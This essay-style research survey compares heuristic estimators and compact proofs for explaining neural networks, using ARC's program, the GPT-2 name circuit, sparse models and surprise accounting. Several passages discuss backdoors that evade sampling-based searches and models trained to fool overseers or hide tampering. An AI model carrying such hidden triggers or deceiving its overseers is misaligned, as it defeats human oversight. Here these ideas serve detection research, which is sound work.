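The curve detectors in the Alignment Research Center's post are a real example of the same problem. The explained part is the 25 weights between the early detector and the later one, and the remainder is everything the later neuron receives from other early neurons. The imagined anti-detector corresponds to the e's that are always the opposite of s.

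If researchers delete the other early neurons, they delete the anti-detector too, and the later neuron appears to respond to curves. If they resample the other neurons, the anti-detector takes its activation from an unrelated image and no longer cancels the signal. The later neuron then responds to curves more strongly than in the intact network, which shows that the explanation is missing something. A proof has to bound the combined effect of all the other neurons. In a heuristic explanation, as in most circuit analysis, researchers presume that there is no anti-detector until someone points one out.

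This default has some basis in probability. If the signs of the weights were random, the chance that all 25 weights from any particular neuron would oppose the early detector's would be 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million. But training favors weights that reduce the loss, and parts that oppose each other sometimes reduce it.

Redwood Research points to an example in the language model GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", some attention heads, called name movers, copy the name "Ann" to the output. Other heads, called negative name movers, make that name less likely. This may help on texts where copying a name would be a mistake, but it only makes predictions worse where copying is right. Someone who studied only the name movers on such sentences would overestimate how much they improve the model's predictions. Researchers found the negative heads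 by looking for other parts that affect the answer, and a heuristic explanation would need the same kind of search.

### A heuristic estimate for Max-of-K

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the heuristic approach on a network of the same design as those in the compact proofs. The network takes ten numbers as input, each with 64 possible values. Wu estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer, on sequences with no repeated numbers. He made a separate estimate for each possible largest number and averaged the estimates, weighting each by how often that largest number occurs.

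The first step needs almost no assumptions. Wu uses the weights to calculate the attention score for each pair of numbers and positions, then uses these scores to calculate the distribution of scores for the largest number and for a randomly chosen smaller one.

The network then converts the ten scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The largest number's share is

X / (X + Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₉),

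where X is the exponential of its own score, and the Y's are the exponentials of the other nine scores. Here Wu presumes independence for the first time, and treats X and the nine Y's as unrelated once the largest number and the last number are fixed. This isn't quite true. The numbers in a sequence are all different, so if one of them is just below the largest, none of the others can be.

The score for each possible answer has four parts: one from the largest number, one from the nine smaller numbers, one directly from the last number in the sequence, and a constant. Wu treats these parts as independent too, although more attention to the largest number leaves less for the others. He also treats each smaller number's share of attention as independent of what the attention head copies from that number, even though both depend on the number's size.

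Wu carries a distribution from one step to the next by dividing it into ten equally likely bins and keeping only the average of each. To add two quantities, his program adds all 100 pairs of averages, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. This discards some of the extremes. In the invented network, two bins would represent each e exactly, as −1 and +1. Adding two e's gives −2, 0, 0 and 2, which the program would group into bins with averages of −1 and +1. The total would never go beyond −1 or +1, however many e's the program added this way, and the estimated accuracy would be 100%. This may be why Wu's estimates consistently fell when he used more bins.

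According to the Alignment Research Center, Wu's explanation very roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. For example, the proof assumes that the numbers come in the worst possible order, while Wu treats every order as equally likely and carries the resulting spread of values forward.

The proven bounds in this table come from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They are averages over 151 other networks that also find the largest of ten numbers.

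| Method | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's heuristic estimate | 99.992% | 99.990% |
| Cubic proof | at least 91.4% | 99.88% |
| Sub-cubic proof | at least 67.4% | 99.88% |
| Quadratic attention proof | at least 39.2% | 99.88% |

The comparison is approximate because the proofs count right answers instead of averaging probabilities, and they cover all sequences, about half of which contain a repeated number. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the estimate and the best bound, which is more than eight percentage points.

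The estimate's closeness to the truth is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a network is almost always right, any method that ignores its small imperfections will also be nearly right. Even mean ablation gives 100% in the invented network, where the true figure is 98.9%. Wu's other test is more informative. He made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight, and compared his estimate of each copy's soft accuracy with the measured value. On average, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high. Wu was fairly satisfied with this, and noted that the method has few adjustable settings and that he hadn't used the test's results to decide how to change it. For a safety application, though, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, because they make a damaged network look better than it is.

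### What each choice costs

Proofs give guaranteed bounds, but the bounds are loose. For the networks that find the largest of ten numbers, the cubic proof shows that the failure rate is at most 8.6%, and the sub-cubic proof shows that it is at most 32.6%. The true rate is about 0.12%. A developer who had only these bounds couldn't distinguish a nearly perfect network from one that fails on one input in twelve.

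In return, the bounds still hold after changes to the input distribution that would invalidate an estimate. Gross and his colleagues point out that their proofs bound each group of inputs separately, so they can produce a guarantee for any mixture of valid inputs, including one that an adversary chooses. Scrubbed averages and heuristic estimates apply only to the distribution the researcher used.

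A heuristic estimate is usually much closer to the truth, but there is generally no limit on how wrong it can be. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, shows this by estimating the number of completed Sudoku grids. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the 81 cells with digits. Each of the 27 rows, columns and three-by-three boxes must contain every digit once, which happens by chance with probability 9!/9⁹. Treating the 27 requirements as independent gives

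9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003

grids, so there should probably be none at all. The real number is about 7 × 10²¹.

The requirements are far from independent. For example, if every row and the first eight columns are correct, the ninth column must be too. Removing that one requirement multiplies the estimate by about a thousand but still leaves it below 1. Wu also tries a better argument, which starts from grids whose boxes are correct and treats only the rows and columns as independent. It gives about 15,000 grids, which is still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

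An estimator can go wrong even when given every relation, because it has to store them in a simplified form. Wu describes such methods as alternating between exact calculation and "projection", which replaces a complicated result with the nearest simple one. In covariance propagation, the simple result is always a normal distribution. For the invented network with independent e's, this method estimates an accuracy of 97.9%, while the true figure is 98.9%. With the hidden bit, it estimates 73.9%, while the true figure is 50%, even though it includes every correlation between the e's. The error arises because nearly half the time, normally distributed noise would be too small to change the answer, whereas the real noise is always either −5 or +5.

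A one-sided selection of true facts can mislead an estimator too. Suppose that in the invented network the first five e's are copies of a hidden bit and the other five are its opposite. They always cancel, so the true accuracy is 100%. Pointing out only that the first five are equal lowers the estimate from 98.9% to 90.6%. Adding that the other five are equal lowers it to 75%. The last fact, that the two groups are opposites, raises it to 100%. The triangle-inequality proof can also use these facts, but its bound would stay at 0% until the last one and then rise to 100%. A new fact can improve a proven bound but never requires lowering it. Wu warns that people may be able to choose arguments that lead an estimator to almost any wrong answer.

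Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a remainder behaves randomly. Wu gives the example of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which concerns large graphs (sets of points, some of them linked). According to the lemma, the points of any large graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the links between almost every pair of groups look random. A heuristic estimate also separates structure from apparent randomness, but usually without a proof that the apparently random part behaves randomly. The Alignment Research Center's algorithm for multilayer perceptrons comes closer to having such a proof, but the center describes the algorithm's accuracy as an average over possible settings of the weights. That gives some assurance when the weights are random, but a trained network could be one of the exceptions.

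ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure. Sampling can guide the search, as it would with the hidden bit, but it provides little evidence about failures too rare to appear in a sample. In reply to a reader, ARC suggested starting with a fact that sampling supports, such as that a model misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million. Researchers would look for the best explanation of that fact, then use the explanation to calculate how likely misbehaviour is. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, could still escape this search, because the sampled behaviour would look the same without it. ARC therefore expects to have to build the explanation during training, so that the explanation can take account of how the backdoor got there.

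## Whether an interpretability finding can serve as a heuristic argument

A heuristic estimator keeps its default guess until someone points out structure that the guess doesn't account for. Interpretability researchers look for structure in networks, so ARC may be able to use what they find. Paul Christiano considered this possibility in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. His example, a variant of the diamond in the vault, is a model that often predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face, either because a person will be standing in front of it or because somebody will tamper with it.

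### Christiano's argument

Suppose researchers find a neuron that represents "a person is in front of the camera". They check that the model predicts faces when the neuron is active, and that the neuron tends to be active when a person ought to be there. Christiano thinks finding this neuron is the hard part of explaining the predictions, because researchers could then check whether a new prediction of a face depends on it. He calls the example a caricature and doesn't expect real models to have such a neuron. The information may instead lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, or in a more complicated function of the activations. ARC and the interpretability researchers would have to find the same direction or function, so ARC's plan can't work unless interpretability makes progress.

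Christiano considers ARC's version of the task less ambitious, since interpretability researchers usually also want an explanation that is small or that a person can follow. An explanation with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, would be useless to a reader, but an automatic search might still find it. If explanations are never larger than the models they explain, a blind search for the explanation should take no longer than one for the model. A program could also improve the explanation in small steps as training improves the model.

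Christiano gave a counterexample to the claim about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. The explanation of some regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. However, a pattern can only cause a noticeable regularity if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much compute as the simulation should find it too. He therefore found it plausible that explaining a model takes no more compute than finding and running it, although he had no strong argument for this.

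ARC may also require more of an explanation than interpretability researchers do. Christiano warns that an explanation that seems intuitively valid may not be a formally valid heuristic argument, and that it is hard to tell without a better definition of such arguments. For example, both checks on the person neuron consist of running the model on examples and observing what happens, but ARC's estimators are not allowed to assume that other inputs would give the same results.

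### What a finding has to provide

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer says that a mechanistic method may never extrapolate from sampled inputs. He also rules out two ways of getting around this restriction. If researchers calculate from the weights how the activations in layer 4 are distributed, then draw 100 samples from that distribution, they can't conclude from the samples that two neurons in later layers are correlated. They also can't derive some very complicated quantity from the weights, average it over 100 samples and treat the result as its true average.

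Winer aims to break a network into simple, independent pieces that can't jointly produce deception. Analysing one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception could arise from interactions between harmless neurons.

These rules and Christiano's camera example suggest four tests for an interpretability finding:

- A program must be able to use it. "This head copies names" is too vague, because a program needs to know which numbers go in and which come out.
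- It must account for the whole behaviour, or leave a remainder that the estimator can safely treat as unrelated to everything else.
- It must follow from the weights. Researchers may discover it by sampling, but the argument itself can't rest on the sample.
- It must separate different mechanisms that lead to the same output, such as an honest picture and a tampered camera.

Interpretability researchers already accept parts of what ARC wants from an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The prediction criterion is close to ARC's, but the definition also accepts an incomplete explanation that only helps someone edit or monitor a network.

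Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to the last test. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer. They require a continuous causal chain rather than a statistical association. But they define the match over a distribution of data, and for a large network researchers would normally measure it on a sample. An explanation can therefore be mechanistic in their sense but not in ARC's.

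In small networks, researchers have turned findings into arguments based on the weights. Two examples are Gabriel Wu's estimate for a Max-of-K network and the integral that describes the modular addition circuit. None of the language model findings below passes all four tests.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that do most of this task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Others use this to turn the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy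 the name they still attend to, "Mary", to the output.

The list of heads is exact, but the descriptions of what they do are mostly in words. The circuit's measured performance also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. They then measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. This gap averages 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit's average differs from that by 0.46, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

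*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define such faithfulness scores ad hoc. It proposes separate measures for how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it resembles the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested the 26 heads with three kinds of replacement, using a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. They also measured how often the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2, separately for prompts that GPT-2 gets right and those it gets wrong.

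| What replaces the other heads | Faithfulness | Same choice when GPT-2 is right | Same choice when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activations from another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to imitate the full model | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

With average activations, the circuit agrees with GPT-2 on almost every prompt but misses most of GPT-2's mistakes. Overall agreement can still be high because GPT-2 is so rarely wrong. In one set of 26,000 prompts it made 225 mistakes, so a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. The circuit reproduced 32 of the 225. If it also disagreed with GPT-2 on 0.5% of the other prompts, as in the table, it would make about 129 mistakes of its own. Its total of 161 would not be far from 225, but about four out of five would be mistakes that GPT-2 doesn't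 make.

Some of this gap could arise because the model's mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with right answers that were equally close, the gap remained for the name task but shrank or disappeared in some of their other tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions.

They then searched for omitted parts that would bring the mistakes back. Adding 63 items to the circuit, each one attention head at one kind of position in the sentence, raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size had much less effect. In one sentence, the restored heads change the name movers' queries, so they select "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as GPT-2 does. The omitted part of the network therefore has structure that matters,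 and an estimator that treated it as independent noise would get the wrong answers and misrepresent what causes them.

Wang and colleagues had already found signs that the circuit was incomplete. When they disabled all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested it by removing the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two stayed similar when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a worst-case search found sets whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original gap of 3.56.

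The circuit also does not cover the network's MLP layers, which the researchers left running throughout. Disabling any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but disabling them all made the model unable to do the task. Someone who measured the layers one at a time and assumed their effects were independent would have concluded that they hardly matter.

One piece of evidence comes close to a deduction from the weights. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers took the network's internal representation of a name, multiplied it by a name mover's copying weights, and converted the result into scores for every possible next word. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A program could repeat this for every name on a list, so it wouldn't need assumptions about names it hadn't checked. It would still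 have to derive the representations, which the researchers obtained by running the network.

The calculation shows what a name mover does with a name once it attends to it, but an estimate also depends on where the head attends. Wang and colleagues measured this on sample sentences and found that the name movers give an average of 59% of their attention to the right name, and the heads that steer them give 51% of theirs to the second "John". They say they don't understand why the steering heads attend where they do, and for lack of time they didn't check the weights in the heads that detect the repetition. An interpretability researcher can treat such checks as a refinement, but an estimator that started from the weights couldn't complete this step without them.

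The circuit does better at separating mechanisms. The name movers could avoid "John" because of the name itself or because of its position in the sentence. By changing one and keeping the other, the researchers found that the signal from the heads that detect repetition is almost entirely about position. They also used the circuit to design sentences that confuse the model. If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect.

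In this experiment, the researchers predicted a failure on a kind of input they hadn't used to find the circuit, and ARC wants explanations to make such predictions possible. But they predicted only the direction of the change, and they note that people could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Some heads also behaved in ways the explanation doesn't cover, such as attending to the second "Mary".

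Automated circuit search won't necessarily fix these problems, because it needs a score to maximize. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size and finds that the one with the higher faithfulness score can be worse at preserving the model's behaviour on held-out tests.

### Features and attribution graphs

Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads and layers. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For a list of activations a, this gives

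a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r,

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and r is the remainder that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A program can use these features directly, without the labels, because it has an exact formula for every f. But the formula alone doesn't determine how often features occur together. Suppose two features are each 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A neuron in the next layer outputs f₁ + f₂ − 1.5 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is active only when both features are 1. If the features are independent, this happens on 0.01% of inputs and the neuron's average output is 0.00005. If they always occur together, the average is 0.005, a hundred times higher. Researchers could easily measure how often the features occur together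 on a sample, but ARC would want them to work it out from the earlier layers and the distribution of inputs.

The remainder r raises the problem of coverage again. An estimator can treat r as independent noise, but this is safe only if r contains no structure that matters for the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders build in assumptions about which structure exists. A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and that the network represents each along a straight line. Some popular designs also discard weak activations, which assumes that small activations are usually unimportant. This could be a bad assumption for finding rare misbehaviour, since a weak signal that the camera has been tampered with might have a large effect on what the model does.

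The label matters when researchers want to separate mechanisms. For example, a feature might be active whenever a face appears on camera. If every example shows a real person, the labels "a person is in front of the camera" and "the screen will show a face" both fit perfectly. They differ only when someone tampers with the camera. Christiano's argument depends on a feature that represents the person, and researchers couldn't tell from additional ordinary examples whether they had found it.

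He also considered the possibility that no efficient method can separate the two cases. Nobody could then train a detector, even with perfect labels for every situation, and in a sense the model wouldn't "know" that it was tampering with the camera. In 2022 he had neither a strong argument that such a method must exist nor a convincing counterexample.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, connect features into a diagram of how a language model arrived at its output on one prompt. "Error nodes" in the diagram represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Including these nodes is more transparent than omitting them, because a reader can see where the explanation is incomplete and how much of the output depends on the missing parts.

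However, an error node measures the features' error without explaining it. If the true value of an activation is 5 and the features supply 4, the error node is 1 and the total is right. If a much worse set of features supplied −20, the error node would be 25 and the total would still be right. Researchers have to run the model on each new prompt to find the error. A heuristic argument would need a rule for the errors on prompts that nobody has run, even if the rule only treated them as independent with an average of zero.

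A diagram of a single prompt also does not establish the general mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit and the full model may compute very different functions that agree on one input, and that adding true connections to the circuit can make it agree less well on that input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* raises a related concern that circuits made of features hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand. These circuits may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanisms.

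### Models with few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse models avoid this layer of interpretation because researchers can read the circuits in the models' own weights. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On a set of simple Python tasks, their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. Someone with the weights can follow this calculation by hand, and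 a program could do the same.

The explanation still doesn't cover everything that might interfere. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. OpenAI's researchers checked the circuit by setting each part of the network outside it to that part's average value, so the evidence that the rest doesn't interfere comes from test inputs. They also found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning on ordinary code outside the task.

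Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. An attention head averages a bracket detector's output over all the tokens so far, which makes the signal proportional to the number of open brackets divided by the length of the text. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give a signal of 0.05, which is weaker than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

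This finding comes the closest of these to a heuristic argument. The prediction follows from what the circuit computes rather than from previously observed failures, and it identifies the inputs on which the usual mechanism fails. It does not give a failure rate. An estimator would also need the distribution of list lengths, the exact threshold and some account of the other connections to calculate one.

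These circuits cover a few tasks that researchers chose for their simplicity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether individual weights in such models make sense across all the text a model normally handles. They set one sampled weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, using conditions such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

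To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function applied. For a good description, this should recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring the weight only where the function didn't apply should recover no more than 25%. The function also had to apply to at most half of all positions, since one that always applied would recover the whole effect. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

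| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights have a reliable description. Each description is a working program, which makes it more precise than the usual verbal label. But most non-zero weights have no reliable description, and the descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The test also relies on the assumption that a function that works on ten samples of text will work on the rest, which is one of the inferences on Winer's list.

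It is also unclear whether the approach will work for the models people care most about. OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect models trained this way ever to match the most capable ones. They have had some early success training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Applying a heuristic argument about the sparse model to the ordinary one would require another argument that the translation holds on untested inputs.

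### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Even a perfect interpretability method couldn't explain all of a network's behaviour from its weights. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because it learned the connection in training, and the reason for that connection lies in American political history. The connection is an empirical regularity, a fact that a network learned from its data and that has no further explanation inside the network.

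If an explanation may take such facts for granted, there must be a limit on which ones. Otherwise researchers could declare it an empirical regularity that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and the explanation would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well. But a rule can also demand too much explanation. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program that looks for the deepest explanation might use its whole compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and never reach the parts of the network where deception could hide.

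Until 2025, ARC expected to treat even some logical facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns, as regularities that could go unexplained. It hoped that a suitable measure of an explanation's quality would direct effort to the facts that matter. But nobody knew how to design such a measure, and it was hard to say why a model's honesty needed an explanation if the value of a queen did not.

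In 2026 ARC took the bolder position that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. If a chess program loses its queen against a known opponent, researchers should be able to calculate from the two programs how much its chances of winning fall, more accurately than they could by playing out games. ARC accepts empirical regularities only when the inputs come from a distribution that nobody has written down, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Researchers may learn facts about that distribution from samples, but they must deduce what the network does with the inputs.

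The "Barack Obama" example then involves two facts. Suppose that "Obama" follows "Barack" in 95% of texts and that GPT-2 always predicts it, so the prediction is right 95% of the time. Researchers may establish the first fact by counting texts, but they have to derive the second from GPT-2's weights. The same rule is strict for the indirect-object circuit because Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and lists of names, places and objects. The distribution is therefore known exactly, and researchers have nothing left to learn about it from samples.

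Winer justifies treating data and networks differently by pointing to their origins. Training has adjusted a model's weights to make the model look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Nothing has adjusted the natural world in this way, so ordinary sampling from it is safe unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data.

Combining sampling with deduction can give a more accurate estimate than sampling alone. Suppose that a network computes x², and that x follows a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and a mean of 1 that the researcher doesn't know. The true average output is 2. With 100 samples of x, the researcher could run the network on each and average the outputs, for an expected squared error of 0.06. Alternatively, the researcher could use the samples to estimate the mean of x, then square that estimate and add 1 to get the average output. The expected squared error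 is then about 0.04. The second method is more accurate because it uses the samples only to estimate the unknown mean and deduces the rest.

Someone could still present a fact about the model as a fact about the data, for example by claiming that the inputs come from a process that discards every input on which the model would misbehave. ARC replies that an explanation should use the simplest facts that suffice. A rule that depends on everything the model does is about as complicated as the model itself, and no ordinary learning method would learn it. By comparison, the link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters.

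This leaves open which facts about the data to learn. ARC proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since training could not have taught the model much more than that. ARC hasn't tested this, and Winer says it has spent very little time on such problems. It first wants to find out whether it can explain networks when every input comes from a known rule.

The division is also less clear when a model relies on the outside world. If a model uses a calculator, an explanation of its success must include the fact that calculators give correct answers, which researchers can learn by observing calculators. If the model hands part of its work to another AI system, that system's good record is weaker evidence, because its training may also have taught it to look good. ARC's approach offers no guarantee about other AI systems that a model builds.

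## What formal scores offer interpretability

Researchers could show that GPT-2's indirect-object circuit matters, but they had no settled way to measure how much of the behaviour it explains. Faithfulness percentages change with the baseline and with whatever replaces the rest of the network. A compact proof has a length and a bound, which are in different units. ARC has proposed two scores. The first, surprise accounting, measures both an explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits, then adds them into a single total. The second measures how accurately a program can estimate the network's average output using the explanation, compared with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

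### Surprise accounting

In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. Alignment Research Center scores an explanation with the sum

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, meaning the times a pattern held when it could just as easily have failed. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

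ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves both read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs. To someone who has noticed nothing about the circuit, this seems as unlikely as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
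|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The pattern in the NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Specifying it adds 15 bits, one for each pair of matching positions, so the total hardly changes. The last pattern adds seven more bits and shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always true and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

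The third row shows a problem for automating the search for explanations. The pattern in the NOT gates is almost useless by itself, so a program that kept only immediately useful findings might discard it, even though the complete explanation depends on it.

Surprise accounting also gives researchers a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. They compare the explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. ARC built this circuit by drawing the top half at random and adding its negation. Someone who drew every gate at random would get the same pattern about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) attempts, which corresponds to 23 bits of optimization. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. The best explanation of this circuit is a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be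 one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, ARC would not expect anyone to improve on treating its outputs as random.

### Lookup tables and short descriptions

Some of a network's behavior is memorized, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a lookup table explains it. Under surprise accounting, the answer depends on whether another explanation has a lower total, counting both the bits needed to state it and the bits of surprise that remain. Suppose that a network gives yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. If someone finds a rule in the network that takes 20 bits to state and predicts 95% of the answers, about 286 bits of surprise remain, so the total is about 306 and the table is a poor explanation. If the network has no such rule, no explanation has a lower total than the table, and ARC regards the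 table as good enough.

This resembles minimum description length, an older principle that favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest combined description of itself and the data. ARC notes that its total is close to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that adds a penalty for a model's complexity to a penalty for its poor fit. But the circuit shows how surprise accounting differs from description length. "The output is always TRUE" compresses all 256 outputs into a few bits, but it doesn't lower the total surprise, because it only restates the fact that needs explaining. Confirming it by running every input just moves the 256 bits from the second term to the first, since each output is like a coin toss that comes out right for no apparent reason.

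A full description of the circuit would also score poorly, but for a different reason. It would have to list the 21 random choices in the top half (seven gates, and 14 places where a NOT gate may or may not appear). Surprise accounting counts only the relations an explanation uses, and an explanation can leave these choices out because the output would be TRUE whatever they were.

All of these figures depend on what counted as likely beforehand. Counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that AND and OR are equally common. If nine out of ten gates in such circuits were ORs, noticing one would add only 0.15 bits.

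The starting figure of 256 bits is even less reliable, because it treats the outputs as independent coin tosses. Among circuits of this shape with randomly drawn gates, the matching pattern alone occurs once in 2²³ draws, so an output that is always TRUE has at most 23 bits of surprise. The explanation therefore removes 233 bits if the reference class is random outputs, and none if it is random circuits. ARC's formula doesn't determine which class is right, and the choice is harder for a trained network. Researchers could compare it with networks that have random weights, with other networks from the same training procedure, or with all networks that perform equally well. Good performance isn't surprising in the last class, so there is nothing to explain.

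ARC hoped in 2024 that a program could minimize total surprise directly. The program would start with a generic explanation that has adjustable parts, such as whether two NOT gates match, and tune them by gradient descent while the network trained. But without a fixed reference class, two such programs could rank the same explanations differently.

### Matching random sampling

ARC's other score avoids much of this trouble because it has a natural yardstick. Alignment Research Center calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. Write M for a network's design, θ for its weights and M_θ(x) for its output on input x. According to a first version of the conjecture, every design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for any tolerance ε:

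- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- The squared error of its estimate is at most ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance of the output over random inputs.
- G is mechanistic, so it never extrapolates from the inputs it has run.

Sampling already meets the first two conditions. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where N is 1/ε² and ε is the tolerance. For a network that is right on 95.3% of inputs, a tolerance of 0.01 allows enough time for 10,000 runs, which give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

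This version has a loophole. The explanation can consist of the number 0.953, which G copies out immediately with no error. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a random "context" c. The explanation has to be in place before anyone draws c, and G must then estimate the average output for that particular context. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

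A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average output. An explanation about the network's size couldn't list all these averages, so it has to describe structure from which G can compute them. A table might fit if the context were only a few bits long, so the conjecture is demanding only for networks with longer contexts. Interpretability researchers could use the same safeguard, fixing an explanation before drawing the questions at random, without accepting the rest of ARC's program.

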